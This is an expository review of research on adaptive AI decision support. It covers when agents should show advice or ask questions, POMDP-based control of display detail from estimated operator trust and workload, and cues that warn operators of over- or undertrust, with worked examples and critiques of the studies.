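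Giacchetta and colleagues first tested their policy on recorded decisions. When people judged whether emails were fraudulent, they were right about 79% of the time without an AI prediction and 76% with one. Accuracy rose to about 81% at best with the policy, when it could show predictions in no more than 30% of cases. At higher limits the advantage disappeared, because the policy showed more predictions that it had wrongly estimated would help. For noisy images, accuracy was about 77% without predictions, 85% when they were always shown and at most 86% with the policy. Showing predictions selectively was therefore little better than always showing them when they were usually helpful.

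The researchers also tried showing predictions in the cases where a classifier was least certain. For emails, this never worked better than showing no predictions. The available advice may not help people with a hard case, so difficulty is a poor guide to how useful the advice will be.

### Whether people accept the advice

The saving of 17 on the blocked road depends on the operator accepting the agent's estimate. If the operator accepts it half the time, the expected saving falls to 0.5 × 20 - 3 = 7. Below 15% acceptance, the message is not worth sending. The general EVDI formula can account for acceptance through the probability of each action, but the agent still has to estimate that probability.

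*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes an algorithm, TeamRules, that advises only when it predicts at least a 50% chance that the person will accept the advice. An agent with a fixed threshold like this can withhold useful messages. On the blocked road, a warning with a 40% chance of acceptance would still save 5 on average.

Even when people read advice, it may improve their decisions less than it could. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats the value of information as an upper limit on that improvement, since people can misinterpret a message or give it the wrong weight. In an experiment analysed in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), AI predictions contained about 65% of the information value available for the task, but the decisions of people who saw those predictions captured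 only about 30%.

Giacchetta and colleagues found a related problem when they tested their policy with 545 people in two new studies. The policy determined when some participants saw predictions, while others requested them when they wanted. Participants with the policy were more accurate on images (80% compared with 77%), but accuracy on emails did not differ significantly. In the email study, participants followed 85% of the predictions the policy showed, compared with 96% of those people requested.

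The researchers connect this to evidence that people prefer outcomes they have chosen. A simpler possible explanation is that people who request a prediction are probably unsure of their own answer and therefore more willing to change it. The study's results are consistent with both explanations. The study also had no group that always received advice, so the live results do not show whether the policy was better than constant advice.

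Giving advice selectively can affect whether people accept it. In Noti and Chen's random-advice group, participants who received advice less often tended to follow it more closely. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this more directly with 455 people making financial decisions. One group received advice on all eight decisions. The other was told that the AI would advise only when it was likely to help, and the AI then withheld advice on two decisions chosen at random. The researchers measured acceptance on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

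Among the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, selective advice raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, although this drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. A filter that raises acceptance among confident operators may therefore leave it unchanged, or lower it, among less confident ones.

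The reason for the increase is less clear. On two decisions where the selective group saw no advice, the AI recommended another good option to the constant-advice group, even to participants who had already chosen well. Confident participants may have become less receptive because the AI kept disagreeing with their good choices, rather than because it gave advice too often.

### When a language-model agent asks questions

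An agent can use the same calculation to decide when to ask the operator a question. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate how much each question's possible answers would improve their next decision, then subtract a fixed penalty for asking. The agent asked the question with the highest net value, or acted if no question's value exceeded the penalty. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight selection and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

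A later comparison, *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable to Dong and colleagues' rule. It tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users, and scored the demand on users' attention by the number of questions, how hard the questions were to read and how avoidable they were. Agents using an adapted version of the rule scored 30.7, slightly above the 29.5 for agents that could ask freely. A limit of one to three questions reduced the score to 13.7.

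The weak point is probably the agent's estimate of a question's value. A separate language model, which Zhang and colleagues had checked against human ratings, rated the questions that passed the rule as less valuable on average than those of unrestricted agents. Under the fixed limit, however, the task score fell from 49.4 to 44.7, compared with 47.4 under the value rule. Which method is better depends on how valuable the user's attention is.

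Reviewing each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced attention cost further, to 12.0, while the task score fell to 43.9.

### What withheld messages could have taught

EVDI values a message only by its effect on the current decision. In the blocked-road example, an estimate of 0.15 appears worthless because the operator continues anyway. But an operator who sees many low estimates and then finds the roads clear learns something about the agent, which can affect how they respond to its next warning.

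Suppose ten such messages take 30 units of reading time and raise the operator's acceptance of later 0.4 warnings from 50% to 90%. Each later warning then saves another 0.4 × 20 = 8 units, so after four warnings the savings exceed the reading time. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti and Donahue, 2025) analyses a similar trade-off using a mathematical model in which an algorithm chooses which facts a person considers. Unfamiliar but informative facts may reduce accuracy at first, then improve it as the person learns how much they matter. The more weight the algorithm gives to future decisions, the more often it selects those facts.

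Extra messages can also make an agent's advice less effective. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, assume that people pay less attention to an agent after it tells them something they would have got right anyway. In their simulation, people were right 91% of the time with well-timed advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. These figures depend on the assumption about attention, which the researchers did not test on people, and on the agent always being right. When they made the simulated people less reliable at familiar tasks, constant advice worked as well as the best-timed advice.

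A designer could avoid some of this conflict by saving low-value estimates for the review after a mission, when the operator can compare them with what happened on each road.

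## Adjusting detail to the operator's trust and workload

Choosing messages by their effect on the next decision leaves open how much supporting detail a recommendation should normally include. A designer can fix that level in advance or let the system adjust it as the operator's trust and workload change. Engineers call the second approach closed-loop control. The system continually estimates trust and workload from the operator's behavior, sets the display, observes the response and corrects its estimate.

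### A robot scout and two kinds of armour

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built such a controller for a simulated reconnaissance mission. Online participants searched 15 buildings per mission as fast as they could. Each building had a 50% chance of containing gunmen, and participants chose light or heavy armour before entering. A search took 3 seconds in light armour, plus 20 seconds of recovery if there were gunmen, and 7 seconds in heavy armour with or without gunmen.

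A robot surveyed each building first and recommended one kind of armour. It was right 70% of the time, and its errors were equally likely to be false alarms or missed gunmen. Participants did not know this success rate.

The least detailed display showed whether the robot had detected gunmen and which armour it recommended. The medium display added a bar that compared the danger reading with the robot's threshold for reporting gunmen. The most detailed display also included seven thermal images from inside the building, which were the only information participants could judge for themselves.

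### When following a fairly reliable robot is a mistake

If the robot recommends light armour and the participant sees nothing else, the chance that the building is empty is 0.7. Following the advice therefore takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while heavy armour takes 7. A participant who knows the robot's success rate should reject this advice, even though it is usually right.

The table gives the average number of seconds lost with each recommendation. The last column assumes the participant can always tell from the thermal images whether gunmen are present.

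| Robot recommends | Wear light armour | Wear heavy armour | Read the images perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 | 7 | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 |
| Heavy armour | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 23 = 17 | 7 | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 7 = 5.8 |

Without the images, heavy armour is the better choice whatever the robot recommends, so the recommendation alone doesn't help a well-informed participant. Over 15 buildings, a participant would lose an average of 120 seconds by following every recommendation, 105 by always wearing heavy armour, and 75 by reading the images perfectly.

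The robot would have to be right more than 80% of the time before its report alone justified light armour, because 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 23 = 7. That threshold depends on how long recovery takes. If recovery took 10 seconds instead of 20, following the same 70%-reliable robot would take 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 13 = 6 seconds on average, and light armour would be the better choice. Whether an operator relies too much on an agent therefore depends on the stakes as well as the agent's reliability.

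### Modelling trust and workload

A controller cannot observe trust or workload directly, so Akash and colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP is a mathematical model of a situation that changes step by step, partly in response to a controller that has only indirect evidence about it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the latest input.

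| Part of the model | In the armour experiment |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Inputs | The robot's recommendation, whether its previous one was right, and the level of detail |
| Observations | Whether the participant agreed with the robot, and how long the answer took |
| Transition probabilities | The chance of moving from one state to another after each combination of inputs |
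| Observation probabilities | The chance of each response in each state |
| Reward | Minus the time lost, with separate weights for armour choices and slow answers |

The level of detail is the only input the controller can set, because the recommendation depends on the building and whether the previous recommendation was right can't be changed.

To estimate the probabilities, Akash and colleagues had 221 people complete one mission with each display. They excluded 25 who took more than about 40 seconds over any answer and fitted a single model to the remaining 196. According to the model, participants had a 0.87 probability of starting with high trust and a 0.69 probability of starting with high workload. They agreed with the robot 97.9% of the time in the high-trust state and disagreed 99.7% of the time in the low-trust state. Their answers took 0.7 seconds on average under low workload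 and 3 seconds under high workload.

In most situations, the most detailed display, which included thermal images, was the most likely to move participants from high trust to low. Akash and colleagues attribute this to participants catching the robot's mistakes. This display was also the most likely to keep workload high. But the medium display was better than the simplest one at reducing a high workload, perhaps because participants with too little information took longer to decide.

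### Updating the estimate

After each answer, the controller updates its belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each hidden state. If b(s) is the old belief in state s, a the latest set of inputs and o the participant's response, the new belief in state s′ is:

b′(s′) = P(o given s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ given s, a) × b(s), divided by the same quantity added up over all states

The sum predicts how the state will have changed, and the factor in front of it corrects the prediction in the light of the response. The correction alone shows how the model behaves. Suppose the probability of high trust is 0.8714 and the participant disagrees with the robot. Leaving out the transition step, the new probability is:

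0.8714 × 0.0213 / (0.8714 × 0.0213 + 0.1286 × 0.9971) ≈ 0.13

One disagreement lowers the trust estimate from 0.87 to 0.13, while one agreement would raise it above 0.999. The model's trust state therefore reflects little more than the participant's last response.

This makes it a poor match for trust as an attitude. A participant who always wears heavy armour, which is the best policy without images, accepts every recommendation of heavy armour and rejects every recommendation of light armour. The model would show this person's trust falling and rising from building to building, even if their opinion of the robot never changed. Consistent with this, the fitted probabilities show that after a recommendation of heavy armour, participants had a better than 91% chance of moving to high trust or staying there. Akash and colleagues describe this as overtrust that reflects participants' caution,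 but it could equally be caution with no particular trust in the robot. They report no comparison with participants' own ratings that would distinguish the two.

The workload estimate changes less abruptly. An answer after 1.19 seconds is equally likely under low and high workload. The probability of high workload starts at 0.69. If we again leave out the transition step, a half-second answer lowers it to about 0.17, and a three-second answer raises it to about 0.99. But a participant who spends three seconds examining thermal images may be using the display as its designers intended.

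### Choosing the display

The controller's reward combines the time lost to the armour choice, including any recovery, with the time the participant takes to answer. Akash and colleagues gave the armour choice a weight of 0.50, 0.91 or 0.95 and the answer time the remainder. At 0.50, a second spent deciding counts as much as a second spent searching. At 0.91 it counts about a tenth as much, and at 0.95 about a twentieth.

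Finding the best policy for a POMDP exactly becomes impractical as the number of inputs and responses grows, so they used an approximation called Q-MDP. It begins by solving an easier problem in which trust and workload are visible. The solution assigns a value Q(s, a) to each display in each state, counting the effects on later buildings at a gradually decreasing weight. The controller then averages these values using its current belief, and selects the display with the highest average:

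best display = the a that maximises Σₛ b(s) × Q(s, a)

This example of the method uses invented figures and leaves out workload. Each cell gives the expected loss over the rest of the mission, so the controller looks for the lowest average.

| Display | Loss if trust is high | Loss if trust is low | Average when P(high) = 0.87 | Average when P(high) = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 110 | 100 | 108.7 | 101.3 |
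| With thermal images | 100 | 108 | 101.0 | 107.0 |

The controller shows the images at 0.87 and removes them at 0.13. A single disagreement can cause a shift of that size, as in the update above.

Q-MDP treats the operator's state as if it will be fully known after the next step. A controller that uses it therefore never chooses a display to find out how much the operator trusts the robot, even when a small test now would improve later choices.

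With equal weights, the controller mostly used the medium display and never showed the thermal images, because they slowed people down too much. With the higher weights, it showed the images when trust was very probably high, so the people most likely to follow the robot without checking received the most information.

The reward calculation probably undervalues the images. It uses a 0.7 chance that a recommendation of light armour is right under every display, and the model's chance of agreement does not depend on whether the current recommendation is right. In the model, images can therefore help after such a recommendation only by making people reject it more often, which reduces the average time from 9 seconds to 7. A participant who reads the images well can reduce it to 4.2 seconds by accepting the right recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones. The model cannot represent this ability,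 which is the main reason for showing the images.

### How the adaptive displays performed

Akash and colleagues tested the controller in two further studies, with 100 and 97 people after exclusions. In one, each participant completed one mission with the images always on and two with adaptive displays, using weights of 0.50 and 0.95. In the other, each participant completed one adaptive mission with a weight of 0.91, one with the medium display and one with the images always on. Only the fitting study included a fixed display with the bare recommendation, so comparisons with that display are between different groups of people.

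Participants chose armour best when the images were always on, but answered more slowly. The adaptive policies fell between the fixed low-detail and high-detail displays on both measures, and came closer to the high-detail display as the weight on armour choices increased. With a weight of 0.91, participants chose better but answered more slowly than with the fixed medium display.

The controller therefore let designers trade decision quality against speed. It did not beat the best fixed display on either measure, which is unsurprising because it could only switch between the same three displays. If the images improve decisions at nearly every building, a policy that sometimes hides them is unlikely to produce better decisions than one that always shows them.

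A fairer test would measure whether the controller made better use of the participant's time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a mission with images takes 85 seconds of searching and recovery plus 45 of deciding, while a mission without them takes 110 plus 15. Switching between the two displays at random, with equal odds, would average 97.5 plus 30. An adaptive policy that did no better than this would fall between the two fixed displays, but would gain nothing from its estimates of trust. One that took 90 plus 25 would have the lowest total. The equal-weight policy was designed to minimise this total, but Akash and colleagues analysed its two parts separately and did not include random switching as a comparison.

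### Independence and rapid changes

To keep the model small, Akash and colleagues assumed that trust and workload change independently once the inputs are known. They also assumed that trust affects only agreement and workload affects only response time. With these assumptions, the model needs 48 separate transition probabilities instead of 144.

The drawback is that the model misclassifies some common situations. An overloaded participant may agree because checking takes too long, and the model classifies this agreement as high trust. The operators who saw only RoboLeader's recommendation in the convoy experiment may have agreed for this reason. A distrustful participant may answer slowly because they are checking carefully, and the model classifies the delay as high workload. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that trust and workload may affect each other directly.

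They also point out that each participant in the fitting study saw the same display for a whole mission, while the controller could change the display at every building. So the model doesn't estimate how such changes affect people. Relearning where to look might add to workload. A participant might also take thermal images suddenly appearing as a sign of danger in that building, when the controller had only reacted to the previous answer. Akash and colleagues suggest refitting the model with data from displays that change.

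### Learning which support works for whom

A single model for everyone ignores lasting differences between people. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) accounts for some of them. Reinforcement learning is a method of finding which action earns the most reward in each situation, and it is "offline" when the system learns from recorded data before anyone uses it.

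Buçinca and colleagues first collected answers from 142 people, who chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person, such as a 31-year-old cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. For each question, the system offered one of four kinds of support, assigned largely at random: no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation on request.

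They then divided the situations into 64 types. The types reflected the concept behind the question, the person's knowledge, whether the AI was right, and the person's need for cognition, a personality measure of how willing someone is to do demanding thinking. For each type of situation s and kind of support a, the system learned a value Q using this rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) - Q(s, a))

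Here r is the reward, α is the size of each correction, and γ is the weight on the next situation, s′. For the policy aimed at accurate answers, γ was zero and r was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so Q is roughly a running success rate. If Q is 0.60 and α is 0.1, a correct answer raises Q to 0.64. The policy gives whichever support has the highest value.

In one test with 316 people, participants were more accurate with this policy than when they always saw a recommendation and explanation. In a second test with 964 people, it also led to higher accuracy than explanations alone or randomly chosen support. These results held for people with low and high need for cognition. In the second test, participants with low need for cognition answered 77% of questions correctly, while the AI was right on 73%.

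The policy beat every fixed display in the comparison, but the most important display left out was a permanent button for requesting advice. How well such a button worked would probably depend on the person. When it was available in the initial study, people with high need for cognition used it 52% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

The larger limitation is that Buçinca and colleagues gave the policy data on whether the AI was right, which they describe as an unrealistic simplification. The policy mostly showed advice when it was correct and often withheld it when it was wrong. No working system has this information, since an agent with this information could correct its wrong answers. The result is best read as an estimate of what well-chosen support could achieve under ideal conditions.

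Even then, people missed much of the possible gain. In the first test, those with high need for cognition were right 59% of the time alone and 75% with the policy, and the AI was right 71.4% of the time. If they had accepted all of the AI's correct answers and kept their usual accuracy on the rest, they would have scored about 88% (71.4 + 0.59 × 28.6).

Buçinca and colleagues also trained a policy to help people learn, rewarding it for how well they later scored without help. People never learned significantly more with this policy than with a fixed display that always showed a recommendation and explanation. In the second test, people with low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also made more errors when the AI was wrong. In the first test, each group trusted one of the learned policies more than the fixed display,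 but in the second, trust did not differ significantly.

### Switching explanations when trust is high or low

Modiste, the 2023 tool that learns which form of support suits each person, relies on people responding to that support the same way over time. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) object that each experience with an AI changes a person's trust and therefore their next response. They made the display depend on the person's current trust and, unlike Akash and colleagues, asked people to report that trust.

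Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower levels of trust. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

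Srinivasan and Thomason tried to correct for both tendencies. If trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. If trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation giving reasons the answer might be wrong. They tested each type of explanation separately. Some participants saw it only at the relevant level of trust, some saw it every time and some never saw it. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

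Compared with no explanation, supporting explanations given when trust was low reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% and improved final accuracy by 10% to 19%. Counter-explanations given when trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. The ranges cover the doctors' task and two versions of the science task, one with an AI that overstated its confidence.

The fixed displays did worse. Doctors were less accurate when they always saw a supporting explanation than when they never saw one. With the overconfident AI, high-trust participants did worse when they always saw a counter-explanation than when they never saw one. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop trusting explanations after seeing many misleading ones, and that people examine counter-explanations less closely when every decision comes with one.

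In these results, the adaptive display did better than both fixed ones, but the statistical tests compared it only with giving no explanation. In a separate experiment, the two adaptive rules did better combined than either did alone. That experiment had no group that always saw arguments on both sides, so the most obvious fixed alternative remains untested.

Comparing only moments of low or high trust is also difficult because an earlier explanation can affect whether a person's trust is low later. The moments in different groups may therefore come from different kinds of people. The supporting explanation also came with a 15-second wait before participants could give a final answer, so some of its benefit may have come from the extra time.

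Srinivasan and Thomason tested delays separately on the science questions. When trust was high, a 10-second pause after the AI's answer reduced overreliance without adding information. When trust was low, a 10-second message before the answer saying that the AI was thinking did not help. A pause may therefore be a simpler remedy than more text for operators who trust the AI too much and have time to spare.

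The adaptive explanations also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in place of the simulated AI. At moments of low or high trust, accuracy was 67.8% with adaptive explanations and 58.4% without them. Each group again had 30 people, and no group always saw explanations.

### Estimating trust without asking

Frequently asking people to rate their trust does not seem to disturb them much. On the science questions, accuracy was 61.9% when participants reported their trust and 60.2% when they did not. But a convoy operator or pilot cannot stop to rate the agent after every decision, so Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the interaction itself.

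They compared five methods of estimating trust. The simplest used the AI's accuracy over the last five problems, while others gave more weight to recent results or factored in the AI's confidence. The best estimates correlated with reported trust at only 0.51. The methods were also poor at finding the moments when an intervention was due, with F1 scores of 0.5 or less. F1 combines the share of such moments that a method finds with the share of its alerts that are correct.

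Suppose trust is low on 20 of 100 decisions, and an estimator has an F1 score of 0.5 because it finds 10 of them and wrongly flags 10 others. The agent would then omit 10 supporting explanations that people needed and give 10 that they didn't, some of which may go to people who already trust it too much. The benefits that Srinivasan and Thomason measured with reported trust would shrink, and their experiments did not test a display controlled by estimated trust.

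Akash and colleagues' controller ran on estimates alone, but it mostly reacted to the last answer. Participants also found out quickly whether the robot had been right. If results arrive late or not at all, there is little data for methods based on the agent's recent accuracy.

### Adaptive systems in 2026

Recent systems use more varied evidence about the operator, but it is still unclear whether adaptive detail is better than a good fixed display. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that used physiological measurements while people worked on a NASA set of simulated flight tasks. Participants gave it an average trust rating of 3.54, compared with 3.20 and 3.04 for two alternatives, and reported the lowest workload with it. But the agent adjusted the automation, not the amount of explanation, so the study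 did not test adaptive detail against a fixed display.

The 2026 studies by Giacchetta and colleagues, in which either a policy or the participant determined when to show a prediction, also measured trust. When predictions were tightly limited, average trust in one study was 3.40 among people who requested them and 2.95 among people whose predictions the policy selected. In the other study, people who requested predictions had the lower average, 2.67 compared with 2.98. Automatic selection therefore had no consistent effect on trust, and neither study compared it with always showing predictions.

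*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for adjusting trust while a system is in use, provides some evidence that static messages can be ineffective. A static warning left the measured trust value unchanged at 21 of the 26 steps where trust was too high. This is a reason to look for a better approach, but it does not show that an adaptive message would have worked.

A test of an adaptive controller depends as much on the fixed display it is compared with as on the controller itself. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) varied the feedback given to people who shared control with a robot that inferred their goal, while keeping the robot's control method the same. Showing the probability that the robot assigned to every possible goal did not consistently improve coordination or trust compared with simpler feedback. The paper recommends making the robot's inferred goal easy to recognise and leaves adaptive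 displays to future work. Outperforming only the fullest display may therefore be an easy test for an adaptive controller, and a short, well-chosen message that never changes would be a harder one.

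## Detecting misplaced trust and issuing a warning

Operators may stop paying attention to a display that never changes. A designer can keep such a display and add a prompt that appears only when the operator's choices suggest misplaced trust. Unlike continuously adjusting the level of detail, this leaves the display unchanged the rest of the time.

### Inferring trust from choices

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) proposed a method that uses four probabilities and is meant for tasks that either the agent or the person can do.

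| Symbol | Meaning | How the system obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| P_auto | The agent's chance of doing the task correctly | From the agent's sensors and algorithms |
| P_man | The person's chance of doing it correctly | From practice runs or the conditions of the task |
| P_trust | The person's estimate of P_auto | Inferred from choices, only as higher or lower than P̂_man |
| P̂_man | The person's estimate of P_man | Inferred in the same way |

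The two conditions are:

Overtrust: P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto

Undertrust: P_trust < P̂_man and P_man < P_auto

If a person leaves a task to the agent, the system assumes that they rate the agent's chances of success above their own. If the person would in fact do better, the system counts the choice as overtrust. This method does not require the exact value of P_trust.

This definition of overtrust is narrower than the usual one in one way and broader in another. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time, and a person who would be right only 50% of the time alone believes the agent is right 80% of the time. The person overestimates the agent, but using it is still the better choice, so the system does nothing. Now suppose the agent is right 50% of the time and the person would be right 75% of the time, but the person estimates the agent's accuracy at 45% and their own at 40%. Choosing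 the agent now counts as overtrust because the person would do better alone, even though they underestimate the agent. They choose it because they underestimate their own ability even more.

People may also choose the agent to save time or do something else meanwhile. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying P_man by a factor, γ, to allow for this. If γ is 0.6, a person's 75% counts as 45%, so leaving the task to an agent that is right half the time is no longer overtrust. Their experiments did not use this factor.

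### One run of the drone task

Participants flew a simulated drone along a route and checked the road for potholes. At each checkpoint, they pressed "Auto" to see the drone's answer and a picture of the road for three seconds, or "Manual" to examine the picture and answer themselves. An indicator always showed how reliable the drone's inspections were.

The weather was good for the first six checkpoints, and the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm darkened the screen, and the drone's success rate fell to 50%. Participants had heard that people inspecting by hand were right about 75% of the time.

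The system flagged every Auto choice made while P_man was higher than P_auto. When it flagged a choice, it gave a cue if it had also flagged at least one of the previous two choices. The choices in this run are invented.

| Checkpoint | P_auto | P_man | Choice | Flagged | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Auto | No | No |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Auto | Yes | No |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Manual | No | No |
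| 9 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Manual | No | No |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Auto | Yes | No |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Auto | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Manual | No | No |

The rule is not triggered by the isolated Auto choices at checkpoints 7 and 10, but it is triggered by the repeated one at 11. The cue appeared just after the participant pressed Auto, so it was mainly useful for later checkpoints. Over six checkpoints in the storm, a participant could expect three correct answers using the drone or 4.5 by hand.

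### What the cues changed

Okamura and Yamada compared four cues with no cue. The visual cue was a red warning triangle, and the audio cue was a tone that fell in pitch. The verbal cue was a written message, "This choice might not be a good idea." The fourth was an animated drone with cartoon eyes. The table gives results for 116 participants.

| Cue | People | By hand, good weather | By hand, storm | d′ in storm | Correct in storm |
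|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Animated drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

The score d′ (d-prime) measures how well participant and drone together told damaged roads from sound ones, with zero meaning no better than guessing. Compared with no cue, the written message raised d′ significantly, by 0.75 standard deviations, and was the only cue that significantly increased inspections by hand.

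The share of correct answers did not differ significantly among the five groups, but the rise from 60% to 72% is about what the change in choices would produce. Participants were right about 86% of the time when they inspected by hand in the storm. If they did 22% of inspections and left the rest to a drone that was right half the time, they would get about 58% right. If they did 63%, they would get about 73%. The message therefore seems to have worked by leading participants to inspect by hand more often, without making them more accurate when they did.

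Of the 194 people who started the experiment, 78 did not reach 15 checkpoints in time and were left out of the analysis. Okamura and Yamada say that these people had steered the drone off the route, but losing 40% of participants makes the groups harder to compare and weakens the result.

The time limit also gave people a reason to press Auto. The researchers estimated that someone who used the drone in good weather and inspected by hand throughout the storm would need 520 seconds to finish all 22 checkpoints, but the limit was 510. Some choices that the system counted as overtrust may have been attempts to finish on time.

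The second experiment, in Okamura and Yamada's *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (2020), largely removed this problem. Its 70 participants had 20 minutes to finish and took about nine on average. They did three blocks of eight inspections, and the weather changed between blocks. Only some participants received the written message. The system now also sent this message for undertrust, when people kept inspecting by hand in good weather. The table shows how often participants inspected by hand.

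| Weather | Message | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

Okamura and Yamada conclude that the message helped in both directions, because only the groups that received it changed their behaviour significantly when the weather first changed. But a significant change in one group and a nonsignificant change in another do not show that the two changes differ, and the paper reports no direct comparison.

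The averages support the conclusion better for overtrust. In the second block, the gap between people with and without the message was 22 percentage points in the storm, about twice its standard error, and 10 points in good weather, slightly less than its standard error. The difference in d′ in good weather was also small (1.47 with the message and 1.39 without).

This is disappointing because people who trust an agent too little need an outside prompt more than people who trust it too much. Participants who pressed Auto saw the road beside the drone's answer and could notice its mistakes. Those who pressed Manual never saw what the drone would have answered, so they could not discover that it had improved. Even so, people without the message learned something from the first two blocks. In the second storm, they inspected by hand 63% of the time.

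A third experiment provides more evidence about undertrust. In *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020), 32 people flew a drone along a ten-kilometre course. They could take over from the autopilot at any time, and the system judged their reliance from the previous 12 seconds of steering. In the first stretch of good weather, when the autopilot was more accurate than most people, participants without cues steered by hand 67% of the time, compared with 51% for those with cues.

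Participants with cues strayed an average of 2.39 metres from the centre line, while those without strayed 3.51 metres. The autopilot alone strayed 2.72 metres, so participants without cues made the result worse by intervening. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Okamura gives an effect size of 2.77 standard deviations, but the test result and group sizes imply about 0.9.

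### A prompt that did not improve accuracy

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), from the University of Western Australia, reports a less encouraging result. Participants managed uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with an aid's advice. All used both a low-transparency and a high-transparency display, and some also received feedback on their trust. When their trust was inappropriate, the feedback included an instruction to take their time and check the display carefully.

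The more transparent display improved how accurately they used the advice, and it also led to faster decisions and lower reported workload. The feedback did not improve accuracy.

| | Drone inspections (2020) | Vehicle missions (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who should inspect the road | Whether to agree with the advice |
| Trigger | Repeatedly choosing the less reliable inspector | Inappropriate trust |
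| Message | This choice might be a bad one | Take time and check the display |
| Comparison group | Reliability indicator without a cue | Both displays without feedback |
| Result | More switching, and higher d′ with the written message | No improvement in accuracy |

The difference between the decisions probably matters most. In the storm, inspecting by hand gave a better chance at every checkpoint, so a participant who acted on the hint once could do the same at later checkpoints. Advice about vehicles can be right on one mission and wrong on the next, and a warning about trust does not show whether the current advice is right.

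When most of the advice is right, a warning lowers the score if it only makes the operator reject more advice at random. The warning can help only if the operator then finds something on the display that distinguishes good advice from bad.

The Australian feedback told participants to look for such information, and the more transparent display contained more of it. But the feedback did not increase the benefit of that display, so a lack of information to check cannot be the whole explanation. Participants may already have been checking as carefully as they could. They may also have been short of time. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment with a similar task, limited participants to 25 seconds per mission.

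Wording is another possible cause. With only two buttons, a message that questions the choice of Auto in effect suggests pressing Manual. "Check carefully" applies equally to someone who accepts too much advice and someone who rejects too much, so participants can't tell from it which mistake they are making. The drone participants also had more obvious room to improve, since those without a cue left 78% of storm inspections to a drone that was right half the time.

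These explanations are all conjecture, because the experiments differ in several ways at once. Testing both messages in both tasks would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the task.

### Why not simply display the reliability?

To detect overtrust, a system must already have an estimate of its own reliability. It could display that estimate and leave the decision to the operator, which would be simpler and more open than monitoring the operator's choices.

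The best reply comes from the drone experiments, whose indicator did exactly this. Participants could see that the drone's reliability had dropped, and could see and hear the storm, but those without a cue hardly changed their behaviour at first. The indicator showed P_auto, but the right choice depended on whether P_auto was higher or lower than P_man. The cue made that comparison for the participants who received it, at the moment they acted on the wrong answer.

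This reply justifies doing the comparison for the operator, but a display could do it too, either by showing both figures ("Drone 50%, you about 75%") or by giving the conclusion ("Inspect by hand during the storm"). Okamura and Yamada tested neither. In the third experiment, Okamura kept the message indirect so that people would reconsider their choice rather than follow the cue blindly. With only two choices, though, people who reconsider press the same button as people who obey.

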